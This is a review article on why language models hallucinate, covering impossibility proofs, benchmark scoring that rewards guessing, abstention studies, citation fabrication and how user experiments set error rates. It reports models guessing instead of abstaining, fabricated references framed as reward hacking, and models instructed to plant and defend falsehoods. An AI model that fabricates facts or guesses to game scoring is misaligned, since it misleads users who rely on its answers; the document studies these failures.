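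The standard axioms of arithmetic prove some sentences about whole numbers, refute others, and leave the rest undecided. An ideal system would say "yes" to every provable sentence and "no" to every refutable one, and could abstain on the undecided ones. Imamura applies a known theorem to show that no program that always answers or abstains can do this.

A technique of Kurt Gödel's shows why. For any such system, one can write a sentence G in the language of arithmetic that amounts to "the system does not answer 'yes' to G". The system's response to G is the result of a finite computation, so the axioms can prove what it is. If the response is "yes", the axioms refute G, and the system should have said "no". If the response is "no" or an abstention, the axioms prove G, and the system should have said "yes". A system that never errs must therefore abstain on G, even though G has a proof.

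Adding G to the system as a special case does not solve the problem, because the amended system has its own G. But the theorem does not establish how common such sentences are. They might make up a negligible share of the questions anyone asks, and Imamura states that the result does not estimate how often real models hallucinate.

The obstacle does not apply in some areas of mathematics. A program can correctly decide every sentence in Presburger arithmetic, which has addition but no multiplication. However, the time this takes grows so quickly that Xu and colleagues include it among their problems that are too hard for fast models. Computability also does not prevent a program from answering questions about a finite list of birthdays or acronyms, because the program could store the answers, so the false expansions of PGGB need a different explanation.

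Bastounis and colleagues (2024) proved a related theorem about systems that reason consistently, meaning that if they answer a question correctly, they also answer every equivalent wording correctly. If such a system always answers, it must hallucinate infinitely often on some classes of problem, including one in basic arithmetic. It can avoid this by working out, at least implicitly, when to say "I don't know". Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, uses the theorem to argue for tests that reward abstention, but cautions that current models may not be consistent enough for the theorem to apply directly.

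### Avoiding falsehoods while covering every truth

Another group of proofs concerns algorithms that generate new valid statements instead of answering questions. In this framework, called generation in the limit, a "language" is an infinite set of valid strings, which could represent the true statements in some field. The algorithm is given a collection of candidate languages, one of which is the unidentified target. It receives more and more examples from the target, and after some finite time every string it produces must be new and belong to the target. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan proved in 2024 that this is possible for any countable collection, meaning one whose members can be put in a numbered list.

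Their algorithm avoids errors by narrowing its output, and may end up producing only a small part of the target language. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) proved in *On the Limits of Language Generation* that, for most collections of languages, an algorithm cannot both avoid invalid strings and remain able to produce every valid string it has not yet seen. Their result covers a large class of models, including those that predict one token at a time.

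Suppose, for example, that the valid strings are either all the whole numbers or all but one, and that an algorithm has seen thousands of examples but never 8. If it always produces a number larger than any it has seen, it will eventually pass the forbidden number, if there is one. But to cover all the valid strings, it has to decide whether 8 is valid.

An adversary who chooses the examples can make that decision go wrong. The adversary withholds 8 while showing the other numbers. If the algorithm keeps including 8, the adversary never reveals it, and the algorithm's outputs include an invalid number forever. If the algorithm drops 8, the adversary reveals it and withholds another number instead. Repeating this forever reveals every number, so all of them were valid, and the algorithm repeatedly left out a valid one.

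If an algorithm is also given examples of invalid strings, it can include every number until it eventually sees the forbidden one, and then exclude it. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that such negative examples make full coverage without errors possible, in the limit, for every countable collection of languages. They suggest that feedback after pretraining could supply these examples to language models.

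Full coverage is also a demanding requirement. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* cites a later result by Kleinberg and Wei that, for any countable collection of languages, an algorithm can cover at least half of the target language in the long run while making only finitely many errors. A chatbot has even less need for full coverage, which would mean being able to state every truth.

The same paper studies algorithms that may go on making errors forever, and measures the share of steps at which they err. This share can tend to zero even if the errors never stop, as when an algorithm errs only at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. Some collections cannot be generated with finitely many errors but can be generated with an error rate that tends to zero. For others, the lowest achievable rate is above zero. For one collection, an adversary can stop any given algorithm from ever producing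 a correct string.

These results prove that some error rate is unavoidable only for uncountable collections of languages, which are too large for any numbered list. Any language that a program can recognise has a finite description, the program itself, and finite descriptions can be put in a numbered list. If every candidate is a language of this kind, Kleinberg and Mullainathan's result applies, and the number of errors can be kept finite.

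### OpenAI's objection

In September 2025, OpenAI said it is a misconception that hallucinations are inevitable, because models can abstain. Later that month, The Star's *Chatbots cannot stop making up fake facts, OpenAI researchers admit* (2025) presented the company's research as an admission that at least two kinds of false statement cannot be eliminated.

OpenAI's preprint argues that hallucination is inevitable only for pretrained models, and it offers a counterexample to *Hallucination is Inevitable*, by Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli. The counterexample is a program with a calculator and a database of questions and answers. It can give the chemical symbol for gold and work out 3 + 8, and it outputs "I don't know" for everything else. It never states a falsehood, so it never hallucinates by OpenAI's definition. But by the definition in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, it hallucinates on nearly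 every question outside its database, because "I don't know" is rarely the one correct output.

Xu and colleagues agree that a model that never answers never hallucinates. They restrict their practical conclusion to "useful" models, which may refuse any number of questions but must eventually answer one that was not in their training data. The diagonal argument then applies to that answer, so the model hallucinates in some formal world.

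OpenAI's calculator example shows how little this establishes. The calculator correctly answers sums it has never been given before, so it is useful in the required sense. Under the diagonal argument, it hallucinates only in a world where one of those sums has a different answer, such as 3 + 8 = 12.

The argument is more reasonable for a model that learns only from examples. Many rules fit any finite set of examples, and the model may learn the wrong one, whereas the calculator's designer built in the rule for addition. Xu and colleagues limit their practical conclusion to models trained only on input-output pairs. They also say that their third theorem does not apply to models that draw on outside sources such as search engines and databases, as many chatbots now do.

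OpenAI's example proves only that a program can avoid hallucination by answering a narrow set of questions, but people want chatbots to answer far more. To be both useful and free of error, a general chatbot would have to recognise its wrong answers before giving them.

### Four claims about "unavoidable"

Much of the disagreement goes away once the word "unavoidable" is attached to a specific claim. There are at least four, and they have different support:

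| Claim | Support | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Every model makes some error on some input | Xu and colleagues | The truth may depend on the model, and abstaining normally counts as an error |
| Models make errors at a rate above zero | Kalai and colleagues | The model is pretrained and calibrated, and many facts appear only once in its training data |
| A model that must always answer makes errors | Imamura, restating classical results | The questions include ones that no program can decide |
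| A useful model that may abstain makes errors | None in general | Kalavasis and colleagues prove a version in which "useful" means able to produce every valid output |

The first claim is the weakest of the four and the one headlines most often exaggerate. The second matters more to users, but its proof does not apply to finished chatbots, which may be less calibrated.

The third claim is hardly in dispute. OpenAI itself accepts that no model could determine the answers to some questions, so a model that had to answer them all would get some wrong. It would also get some everyday facts wrong, such as birthdays missing from its training data.

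OpenAI denies the fourth claim, and none of these proofs refutes that denial. Imamura's theorem allows for a system that never errs, provided that it sometimes abstains on questions with provable answers. How often a chatbot would have to abstain in practice depends on how well it can judge its own uncertainty. OpenAI argues that this can be easier than being accurate, and gives the example of a small model with no knowledge of Māori, which can simply decline a question in Māori. A model with some knowledge of Māori has to estimate its confidence in each answer, which is harder. Most questions put to a large chatbot are of this harder kind, and only tests can show how well it handles them.

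## Tests on current models: guessing, abstaining and searching

After pretraining, developers can train a model to say "I don't know." Today's chatbots abstain on some questions but still guess on many others. Kalai and colleagues argue that models keep guessing because the tests developers use to compare them reward it.

### Why guessing pays

Most of these tests, known as benchmarks, give one point for a correct answer and zero for anything else. If a model gives its most likely expansion of PGGB a 10% chance of being right, answering with that expansion earns 0.1 points on average. A wrong answer earns zero, the same as "I don't know", so guessing can raise the model's score but never lower it. Kalai and colleagues prove that guessing earns more on average than abstaining whatever probabilities the model assigns, because at least one possible answer must have some chance of being right.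 The gain is largest in multiple choice. Ravikumar notes that random guessing on a test with four options per question earns an average of 0.25 points per question.

Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found only one, WildBench, that gives any credit for admitting uncertainty. In WildBench, language models grade responses to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. Even there, "I don't know" may score only 3 or 4 because it does not help the user, while a fair response with some hallucinations can score 5 or 6.

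This kind of scoring can rank the less reliable model higher. When Kalai and colleagues reran SimpleQA on their two OpenAI models, o4-mini answered 20.6% of questions correctly and GPT-5-mini only 16.0%, but o4-mini was wrong more than three times as often. They then told both models to make their best guess if unsure. GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining, and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%, while its errors rose from 20.8% of questions to 76.7%. Fewer than one in ten of its extra guesses were right, so most of its earlier abstentions had avoided wrong answers, for which accuracy scoring gave it no credit.

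Benchmark scores affect what users get because developers use them to choose data, designs and training methods. Ravikumar describes a more direct route, in which developers train models on benchmark questions and reward only correct answers. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) extends the argument to human and automatic raters, who will reward fabricated citations as readily as real ones if they do not check them.

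The argument is plausible, but Kalai and colleagues did not test it by training the same model under two scoring rules. A developer can also release a model that often abstains, such as GPT-5-mini, even though abstaining lowers its accuracy score.

### Charging for wrong answers

A penalty for wrong answers can make abstaining worthwhile. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L. If the model's best answer has probability p of being right, the expected score for giving it is

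p − L(1 − p) = p(1 + L) − L

This is above zero, the score for abstaining, only when p is greater than L/(1 + L).

With a penalty of 3, the threshold is 75%, where answering and abstaining have the same expected score. A model that is 80% sure should answer, since its expected score is 0.8 − 3 × 0.2 = 0.2, but at 70% it should abstain, since the expected score for answering falls to 0.7 − 3 × 0.3 = −0.2.

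| Penalty for a wrong answer (L) | Answer only if more than this sure | Expected score for answering when 80% sure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.8 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.6 |
| 3 | 75% | 0.2 |
| 9 | 90% | −1.0 |

A benchmark can create the same incentive without negative scores by giving partial credit for abstaining. For a threshold of 75%, a correct answer would earn 1 point, an abstention 0.75 and a wrong answer nothing.

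No single penalty suits every question. Kalai and colleagues note that inventing the meaning of an acronym usually does less harm than inventing the capacity limit of an elevator. If a benchmark applies a penalty without announcing it, the model cannot determine how sure it should be before answering. They therefore propose open rubrics, which are test questions that include the scoring rules for errors and abstentions. Students usually know these rules when they take an exam and adjust their guessing accordingly.

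### A test with the scoring stated

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested open rubrics on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. They wanted to know whether the scoring would encourage a developer to adopt a simple method of reducing hallucination, in which a model answers each question twice and judges whether its answers agree. The model gives its first answer if they agree and abstains otherwise.

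The first two columns of figures below come from the ordinary test, where the question includes no scoring rules. The share of wrong answers is the accuracy minus the reported score with a penalty of 1. The last two columns show the scores when the question includes the penalty. Each cell gives the result without the agreement check, then with it.

| Model | Correct, scoring unstated | Wrong, scoring unstated | Score, stated penalty of 0 | Score, stated penalty of 1 |
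|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

For GPT-5, the check removed about four wrong answers for every correct answer it lost. The share of the model's given answers that were wrong fell from 47% to 25%. A benchmark that counts only correct answers would show only the drop in accuracy from 49% to 42%, so a developer who cared about that benchmark would have a reason to leave the check out. The check cannot catch an error that the model makes twice, which helps explain why GPT-5 was still wrong on 14% of all questions.

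With an open rubric, the method raised all four models' scores at every penalty tested (0, 1, 3 and 9). Abstaining cannot help when errors carry no penalty, so at zero Kalai and colleagues instead had the model pick the better of its two answers. The small gains at zero come from that choice, and abstaining would still have lowered accuracy.

Much of the agreement check's benefit at higher penalties comes from the penalty itself. Even when the question did not mention scoring, the check raised all four models' scores under a penalty of 1 applied afterwards, with GPT-5's rising from 0.05 to 0.28. Stating the penalty in the question separately changes how models answer, and without the check it raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22.

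The models generally abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by never answering. With a penalty of 3, a negative score means that more than a quarter of the answers were wrong, although the models were instructed to answer only if they were more than 75% likely to be right.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a confidence threshold, so the ordinary test is closer to real use in this respect. A model that abstains well when given a threshold may still guess when someone simply asks a question. A developer could add a threshold to the instructions that accompany every conversation, but would have to choose one level of caution for questions about acronyms and questions about elevators. The scoring also has only three categories, and does not reward a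 model for offering a useful guess with a clear warning.

### Reasoning and the failure to abstain

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before answering. Developers often train them by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers are easy to check, such as school mathematics. If only a correct final answer earns a reward, declining to answer earns nothing, so training favors guessing over abstaining, as the benchmarks do.

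Ravikumar cites two studies that found such training harmful. Kirichenko and colleagues (2025) built AbstentionBench, which tests abstention on 20 datasets, and found that fine-tuning for reasoning made abstention 24% worse on average, even in domains the training covered. That average comes from only two pairs of models. Yin and colleagues (2026) gave models requests when no suitable software tool was available. Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems that involved no tools made the models more likely to call a tool anyway. Ravikumar's explanation is that the training teaches a general habit of always producing an answer.

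OpenAI's gpt-5-thinking-mini, a reasoning model, abstained on about half of the SimpleQA questions, so reasoning does not make guessing inevitable. The reward for abstaining probably matters more than whether the model reasons first.

A model may also contain information that a question is unanswerable and still answer it. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined ten models that are small by current standards, with 3 to 14 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). Their tests mixed answerable questions with three kinds of unanswerable ones: open questions with no definite answer, questions about a passage that does not contain the answer, and multi-step questions with a necessary document removed.

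Before a model writes anything, it scores every possible first token. Nguyen and colleagues took the highest score among tokens that begin an answer and subtracted the highest score among tokens that begin an abstention, such as "Unsure". A positive difference predicts that the model will answer, and the sign of the difference matched what the model did in 97.6% of cases.

The difference helps predict whether a question has an answer. When one answerable and one unanswerable question were picked at random, it was higher for the answerable one about 81% of the time. But for 27% of the unanswerable questions it was zero or above, which favours answering. That share ranged from 11% in the best model to 41% in the worst.

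To find the parts responsible, Nguyen and colleagues attached a dial to each of the model's components and trained the dials to widen the gap between answerable and unanswerable questions. They pushed all the dials towards fully on in one run and fully off in another. Typically, about 5% did not move as pushed, which marked their components as the ones of interest. The components that favour answering tend to act in earlier layers than those that favour abstaining, which are often too weak to reverse the result.

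Moderately amplifying the abstention components cut answers to unanswerable questions from about 30% to 20%, but raised abstentions on answerable ones from 32% to about 42%. A small program trained on these components' activity did better. It correctly classified whether to answer 81.4% of the time, compared with 69.2% for the model's own first-token preference, and wrongly abstained on only 12.7% of answerable questions. A similar program that used randomly chosen components did about as well as the model alone, so the gain seems to come from the abstention components in particular.

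These results support OpenAI's view that a model could abstain better without learning more facts. But removing the components that favour answering also made the models answer more often, so the mechanism is more complicated than it sounds. The study does not cover wrong answers to questions that do have answers, such as what PGGB stands for.

The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* describes a test in which researchers in Switzerland and Germany asked models 350 short questions. The models tended to abstain when asked about things that do not exist, but hallucinated far more often about real but obscure things, such as rarely cited papers and artworks in local galleries. The researchers attribute this to scraps of information in the training data, which are enough to trigger an answer but not enough to make it correct.

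### Error rates in late 2026

The best models now make far fewer errors than those of a year earlier. The AA-Omniscience index subtracts wrong answers from right ones. When Jackson and colleagues launched the benchmark in November 2025, all but three of the models tested scored below zero, and the best scored only slightly above it. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis released version 1.1, which drops questions that had become too easy. By the start of November, the top score on this harder set was 54, from Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at its high effort setting.

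The models probably did not get their high scores by memorising test questions. Artificial Analysis publishes only some of the questions, and scores on the public and private questions differed by an average of 0.2 points across 86 models.

On the same date, Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%. The hallucination rates are shares of only the responses that were not correct, so they do not give the chance that an answer is wrong, though that can be calculated from the index.

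Claude Fable 5.1 had an index of 46 and answered 68 of every 100 questions correctly, so it must have answered 68 − 46 = 22 incorrectly. The other ten responses were abstentions or partially correct answers.

Gemini 4 Carbon's accuracy follows from its index of 54 and its hallucination rate of 11%. If c is the number of correct answers per 100 questions, then 0.11 × (100 − c) are wrong, and

c − 0.11 × (100 − c) = 54

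which gives a c of about 59.

| | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers per 100 questions | 68 | about 59 |
| Wrong answers per 100 questions | 22 | about 5 |
| Wrong answers as a share of answers given (counting partial answers as abstentions) | 24% | about 7% |

Fable gives about nine more correct answers per 100 questions than Carbon, but also about 17 more wrong ones. Carbon is therefore the better choice whenever a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a correct answer does good. This will usually be true when a user cannot easily check the answer.

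Argon had an even lower rate, 4%, but its index was not among the top three, the lowest of which was 46, so it must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly. The questions are also deliberately difficult, so error rates on everyday ones should be lower.

### A published rate that changed twice

The small hallucination rates that companies now publish are sensitive to details of the test. OpenAI's figure for GPT-6 Astra went from 4.2% to 2% and back within about a day. Forlini found that the figure for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. Astra's reported rate was therefore about two thirds or almost four fifths lower than Sol's, depending on when someone read the page.

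OpenAI says the noise between test runs can amount to a few percentage points, which could be as large as Astra's rate. The undisclosed number of test items matters because chance could easily produce a 2.2-point gap between two runs of 100 questions, but would almost never produce one that large between two runs of 5,000.

Chance does not fully explain the changes, because both models' figures fell together and then returned to exactly their earlier values. This looks more like a change in the test's setup or a switch between sets of results. OpenAI's page also carried a disclaimer that scores are the maximum at any effort setting, so the rates may be lower than those of the model most people use in ChatGPT.

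### What web search fixes

With web search, models can correctly answer nearly all short factual questions like those in SimpleQA. According to The Decoder, GPT-5 Thinking reached 95.1% accuracy with search. That is close to the ceiling, because around 3% of the benchmark's items are thought to contain mistakes.

The same researchers built a harder test, HalluHard, which resembles how people use chatbots for serious work. It has 950 opening questions about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming. A second model plays the user and writes two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three turns. The test checks whether a cited source exists and whether it supports what the model says about it.

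In results from early 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in about 60% of cases without search and about 30% with it. With search, GPT-5.2 Thinking's rate fell from 53.8% to 38.2%. The Decoder does not say whether a "case" is a whole response or a single claim, so these figures are hard to compare with other rates. Both companies have since released newer models, so the figures are a poor guide to today's rates and more useful for showing which errors search removes.

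The researchers separated two kinds of error on the research questions:

| Model | Cited source does not exist | Source does not support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 without search | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 29.5% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking with search | 6.4% | 51.6% |

Search removed most of the invented sources, but unsupported claims remained common. In one example, a model cited the real SimpleQA paper but made up some of its contents. This kind of error is harder to catch than an invented source, because a user who looks up the paper will find it and has to read it to see that it doesn't support the answer.

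Commercial legal research tools also make errors, even though they query a database of cases before answering. A 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues, cited in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, found error rates of 17% to 33%.

Search also depends on what the model already knows. Jackson and colleagues give the example of a question about MCP, which in software usually means Model Context Protocol. A model that does not know this may search for "Multi Client Persistence" instead. A chatbot could make the same mistake with PGGB by guessing what it stands for and then searching for evidence about that guess.

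Hallucination rates rose with each turn of a conversation, and between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references from the first turn appeared again later. The researchers attribute the rise to models building on their own earlier mistakes, which remain in the text that the model reads before each response. In programming, however, rates fell in later turns, possibly because the user's requests narrowed from building a whole program to fixing one function.

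HalluHard gives a more favourable picture of reasoning than AbstentionBench does. Reasoning generally reduced hallucination, but more of it did not reliably help, because models that reasoned for longer wrote longer answers with more claims to get wrong. DeepSeek's reasoning model did no better than its ordinary chat model. The two benchmarks' results are compatible, because reasoning can improve a model's answers to questions it is able to answer and still make it less likely to decline those it cannot.

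### Do new models still invent references?

In 2023, Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT to write short literature reviews and found that 55% of the works cited by GPT-3.5 did not exist. In *The shelf life of LLM findings* (2026), Queen and Zou sent the same prompts to newer models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and found that they rarely fabricate citations, though some still do.

This was one of 50 widely cited findings that Queen and Zou retested on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They fitted a trend line for each finding and called it expired if no more than a fifth of the original effect remained by the end of September 2026. They found that 22 had expired, including the one about citations, and another 17 had weakened, including the one about hallucination in niche subjects. An expired finding can still hold for some models. A fifth of 55% is 11%,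 so the citation finding could count as expired with a fitted rate of about one citation in nine.

A study published two months earlier seems to contradict the result on citations. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed one reference from each of 69 passages from biomedical papers and asked 26 models, without web search, to supply it. Overall, 55.4% of responses named a paper that appears in none of four bibliographic indexes. For the five models released in 2026, the figure was 35.3%.

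The difference between the tasks probably explains much of the gap. A model writing a literature review can choose what to cite and stick to famous papers. Topaz and colleagues asked for a reference to fit a particular sentence, along with its authors, journal, year and identifier. In 50 of the 69 passages, the reference they removed was a fabrication that had appeared in print, so there was no real original for the model to recall. Their newest model also dates from May 2026, four months before the newest in Queen and Zou's study.

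*Dreaming Up Authors* (2026) asked three models who wrote various academic papers. For papers with at most two citations, every model had a hallucination rate above 98%. For the most cited papers, the rate fell to about 36% for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, and 17% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. This fits the idea that models learn facts through repeated exposure, although a paper's citation count is only a rough guide to how often it appears in training data.

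In tests by Topaz and colleagues, the model with the lowest fabrication rate also abstained the most. Claude Opus 4.8 invented references in 10.2% of its responses and declined to give one in 52.1%. Of the references it did give, 21.3% were fabricated. The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely declined and fabricated 13.0% of the time, so a reference from it was more likely to be real than one from Opus 4.8.

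Even when a cited paper exists, however, the reference can be wrong. When Sonnet 4.5 named a real paper with a working identifier, it gave the right authors only 28.7% of the time. Models typically got the first author right and invented the rest. No model gave a fully correct reference in more than 54.6% of its responses. Topaz and colleagues suggest taking the whole bibliographic record from a database instead of letting the model fill in the details.

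New models fabricate references less often, but this has not yet reduced the number of fabricated references in scientific papers. UA.News' *New AI models almost stop inventing academic references* reports Topaz's warning that they have become more common since 2023, probably because more people now use language models, including older ones.

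## How experimenters set an error rate

Besides being too rare for most experiments on users, a good model's natural errors cluster in certain questions. In *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025), chatbots hallucinated more often with human users than with a program that played the user. People tended to ask for very specific things, such as a particular weather forecast or a web address for learning a skill, and these requests more often exceeded what the chatbot could do. (Part of the gap may come from the counting, since the people flagged errors in their own conversations while outside annotators checked the program's.)

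Errors also depend on how a question is worded. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) distinguishes errors that disappear when someone rephrases the question from those that recur whatever the phrasing. If two participants ask a live model the same question in different words, one may therefore get a right answer and the other a wrong one.

Question difficulty causes a more serious problem. Suppose participants accept 80% of a live model's correct answers and 60% of its wrong ones. They may have spotted some of the errors, or they may be more cautious about any answer to an obscure question, which is the kind models mostly get wrong. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter has to randomly assign people to see either a right or a wrong answer to the same question.

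### Four ways to produce the errors

Most experimenters control the errors in some way. The methods table in the review by Blanchard and colleagues describes the errors as naturalistic in only one of the 18 studies.

The simplest approach is to prepare right and wrong answers in advance. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) did this for 12 factual questions with two possible answers each. They asked ChatGPT to explain why each answer was correct, and presented the explanations as the work of a fictional model called Theta. This method gives experimenters full control over what participants read, but an explanation written to support a wrong answer may include the truth by accident. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, while none of those for right answers did. In one, ChatGPT wrote that more than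 two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes it about half. Prepared answers also rule out conversation, so participants could write a follow-up question to Theta but never saw a reply.

A researcher can make a wrong answer by altering a correct one. Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Fakes of Varying Shades*, had GPT-3.5 answer questions from a public test, checked the answers by hand, and had the model produce a minor and a major falsehood from each. The correct answer to one question was that the sun looks white from space. The minor falsehood made it pale violet, and the major one made it neon green. Two models checked that the altered answers differed in meaning from the originals. *Catch Me if You Search* (2025) used similar prompts, with an instruction to keep the altered response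 believable.

Altering an answer can change more than the fact. The pale violet answer opens with "Surprisingly", and the neon green one describes the sun's colour as a closely guarded secret of space agencies. A participant who rejects the neon green answer may be reacting to the melodrama rather than the colour.

Software can also alter answers during a conversation. In *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots*, Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues (2026) built a tool that let children make their own chatbots. If a grading model gave a child's settings a low mark for clarity, specificity or coherence, the system rewrote the chatbot's replies to be fluent but false until the settings improved. This may suit a lesson on writing instructions, but it does not set an error rate, because children who wrote vaguer instructions saw more errors. Those children probably differed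 from the others in other ways too.

A third approach is to tell a live model to insert falsehoods. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) put 11 false details about an article into GPT-4's hidden instructions and told it to stand by them if challenged. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) assigned GPT-4.5 one of two answers to a reasoning question and told it to argue for that answer as persuasively as possible. They chose the answers so that the assistant was right in all, half or none of a participant's first four conversations.

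Participants can then talk to the model freely, but the experimenter no longer controls everything they read. A planted falsehood appears only if the conversation reaches its topic, and the model may generate other false claims to support it. Jones and colleagues found that the model had trouble defending some wrong answers coherently. A model instructed to persuade may also behave differently from one that makes a mistake on its own. Liu and colleagues accept that planted errors lack the randomness of natural ones, but point out that unaltered models often stick to a wrong answer too.

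Finally, a researcher can collect natural errors and show them at a chosen rate. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) asked GPT-4.1 each question repeatedly, at a setting that makes its answers vary, until they had a right answer and a wrong one. Each participant saw three right answers and three wrong ones.

Collections of natural errors go out of date. Yazan and colleagues planned to use questions that two models had both answered badly in an existing collection, but newer models could answer most of them. The researchers kept one question and wrote five others that they expected to confuse a chatbot. New data can also change the correct answer, as happened shortly after the experiment with the question about which country has the most forest per person. Selecting and editing the errors also makes them less natural. The researchers discarded answers with broken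 links and trimmed others so that right and wrong answers had a similar structure, which removed clues that a real user might have noticed.

### Choices in the design

An experimenter can fix either the number of errors or the probability that each output contains one. With a fixed number, everyone in a 10% group sees one error in ten outputs. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) used exact counts of one, three and five errors in its diagram experiment. With a fixed probability, each output is drawn at random, so some people in the 10% group see no errors and others see three. Exact counts avoid this variation, but they are less like real use, and a participant who knows the total can work out how many errors remain. Someone who knew that four of eight answers were wrong, and had already found four, could safely accept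 the rest. Kim and colleagues used four wrong answers in eight but did not tell participants.

Experimenters can assign different error rates to different participants or show each participant several rates. Jones and colleagues assigned each person to one rate. Showing each person several rates would require fewer people, but the first rate would affect how they respond to the second. Someone who has just seen five errors in ten answers will be biased when judging a more accurate chatbot. Many studies instead hold the rate constant and vary only whether each answer is right. These studies can compare responses to right and wrong answers, but they cannot show what would happen if errors were rarer.

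The experimenter must also decide which items will contain errors. Kim and colleagues assigned the errors at random. Nahar and colleagues used a Latin square, in which the answer types rotate across questions. They divided 54 questions into three groups of 18, and each group into three blocks of six. Some participants saw correct answers to the first block, minor falsehoods for the second and major falsehoods for the third. Other participants saw the same blocks with the answer types rotated. Everyone saw six answers of each type, so two thirds of the answers were false. Across participants, every question appeared in all three versions, so no answer type had more than its share of hard questions.

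Jones and colleagues chose items separately for each person. Participants first answered 30 questions alone, then discussed four they had answered confidently, two correctly and two wrongly. An assistant that is always right agrees with the participant on the two correct answers and disagrees on the two wrong ones. An assistant that is always wrong does the reverse, so both agree with the participant half the time. This matters because people tend to trust advisers who agree with them.

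The order of the questions matters because an error in the first answer may affect how people read the rest. Yazan and colleagues shuffled the questions and controlled for whether the first answer was right. Anthis and colleagues used only two orders, easiest first and hardest first, to make any pattern in the errors easier to spot.

Participants may or may not learn which outputs were wrong. In their first experiment, Jones and colleagues revealed the correct answer after each conversation, and in their second they did not. Afterwards, participants rated how often the assistant had been wrong, on a scale from 1 to 7:

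| Assistant's errors in the first four conversations | Rating with feedback | Rating without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| none | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| half | 4.6 | 4.0 |
| all | 5.6 | 4.0 |

Without feedback, people could not tell an assistant that was wrong half the time from one that was always wrong. The error rate an experimenter sets may differ a lot from the rate participants perceive.

Participants who can check answers elsewhere may find errors that the experimenter expected them to miss. Jones and colleagues excluded anyone who admitted using outside sources. Kim and colleagues let people click on the links in Theta's answers but asked them not to run their own searches. Yazan and colleagues allowed any source and logged the pages visited with a browser extension, though participants could delete entries from the log. Banning outside sources makes the result easier to interpret, but it removes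 people's main defence against plausible falsehoods.

Payment affects whether checking a source is worth the effort. Kim and colleagues paid everyone $3.75, so a participant who spent five minutes checking a source earned no more than one who guessed. Yazan and colleagues added £0.10 per question for accuracy. Anthis and colleagues had people bid for the chance to use the AI tool, so misplaced trust cost them money. But these sums are tiny compared with what someone could lose by acting on a wrong answer about medicine or law.

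Experimenters also need to know whether participants noticed the errors. Yazan and colleagues disabled the next-page button for ten seconds and later asked which option the chatbot had chosen. This check confirms that participants saw the answer but doesn't show whether they doubted it. Asking whether an answer is accurate can make people suspicious, so Nahar and colleagues recorded whether participants would like or share an answer before asking them to rate its accuracy. Excluding everyone who missed the errors would bias the sample toward unusually vigilant people.

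Measuring the falsehoods that end up in a participant's work has a different weakness. Liu and colleagues divided the number of falsehoods that people kept by the number planted. If the number planted includes falsehoods that never came up in the conversation, a participant who asked few questions would look cautious without having rejected any falsehoods.

### Sensitivity and response bias

If participants follow a chatbot's answer 80% of the time, they may be judging well or accepting nearly everything. Signal detection theory separates sensitivity (the ability to tell right outputs from wrong ones) from response bias (the willingness to accept outputs whether they are right or wrong).

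Let H be the share of correct outputs that people accept and F the share of wrong outputs that they accept. The standard measures are

sensitivity d′ = z(H) − z(F)

bias c = −[z(H) + z(F)]/2

where z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve. A negative c means that people lean towards accepting. For most purposes, the plain difference H − F and the average of H and F tell the same story. The results of Kim and colleagues show why both are useful:

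| What Theta's answer included | Agreed when right (H) | Agreed when wrong (F) | Difference (sensitivity) | Average (willingness to accept) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 points | 72.7% |
| explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 points | 80.5% |
| sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 points | 70.8% |
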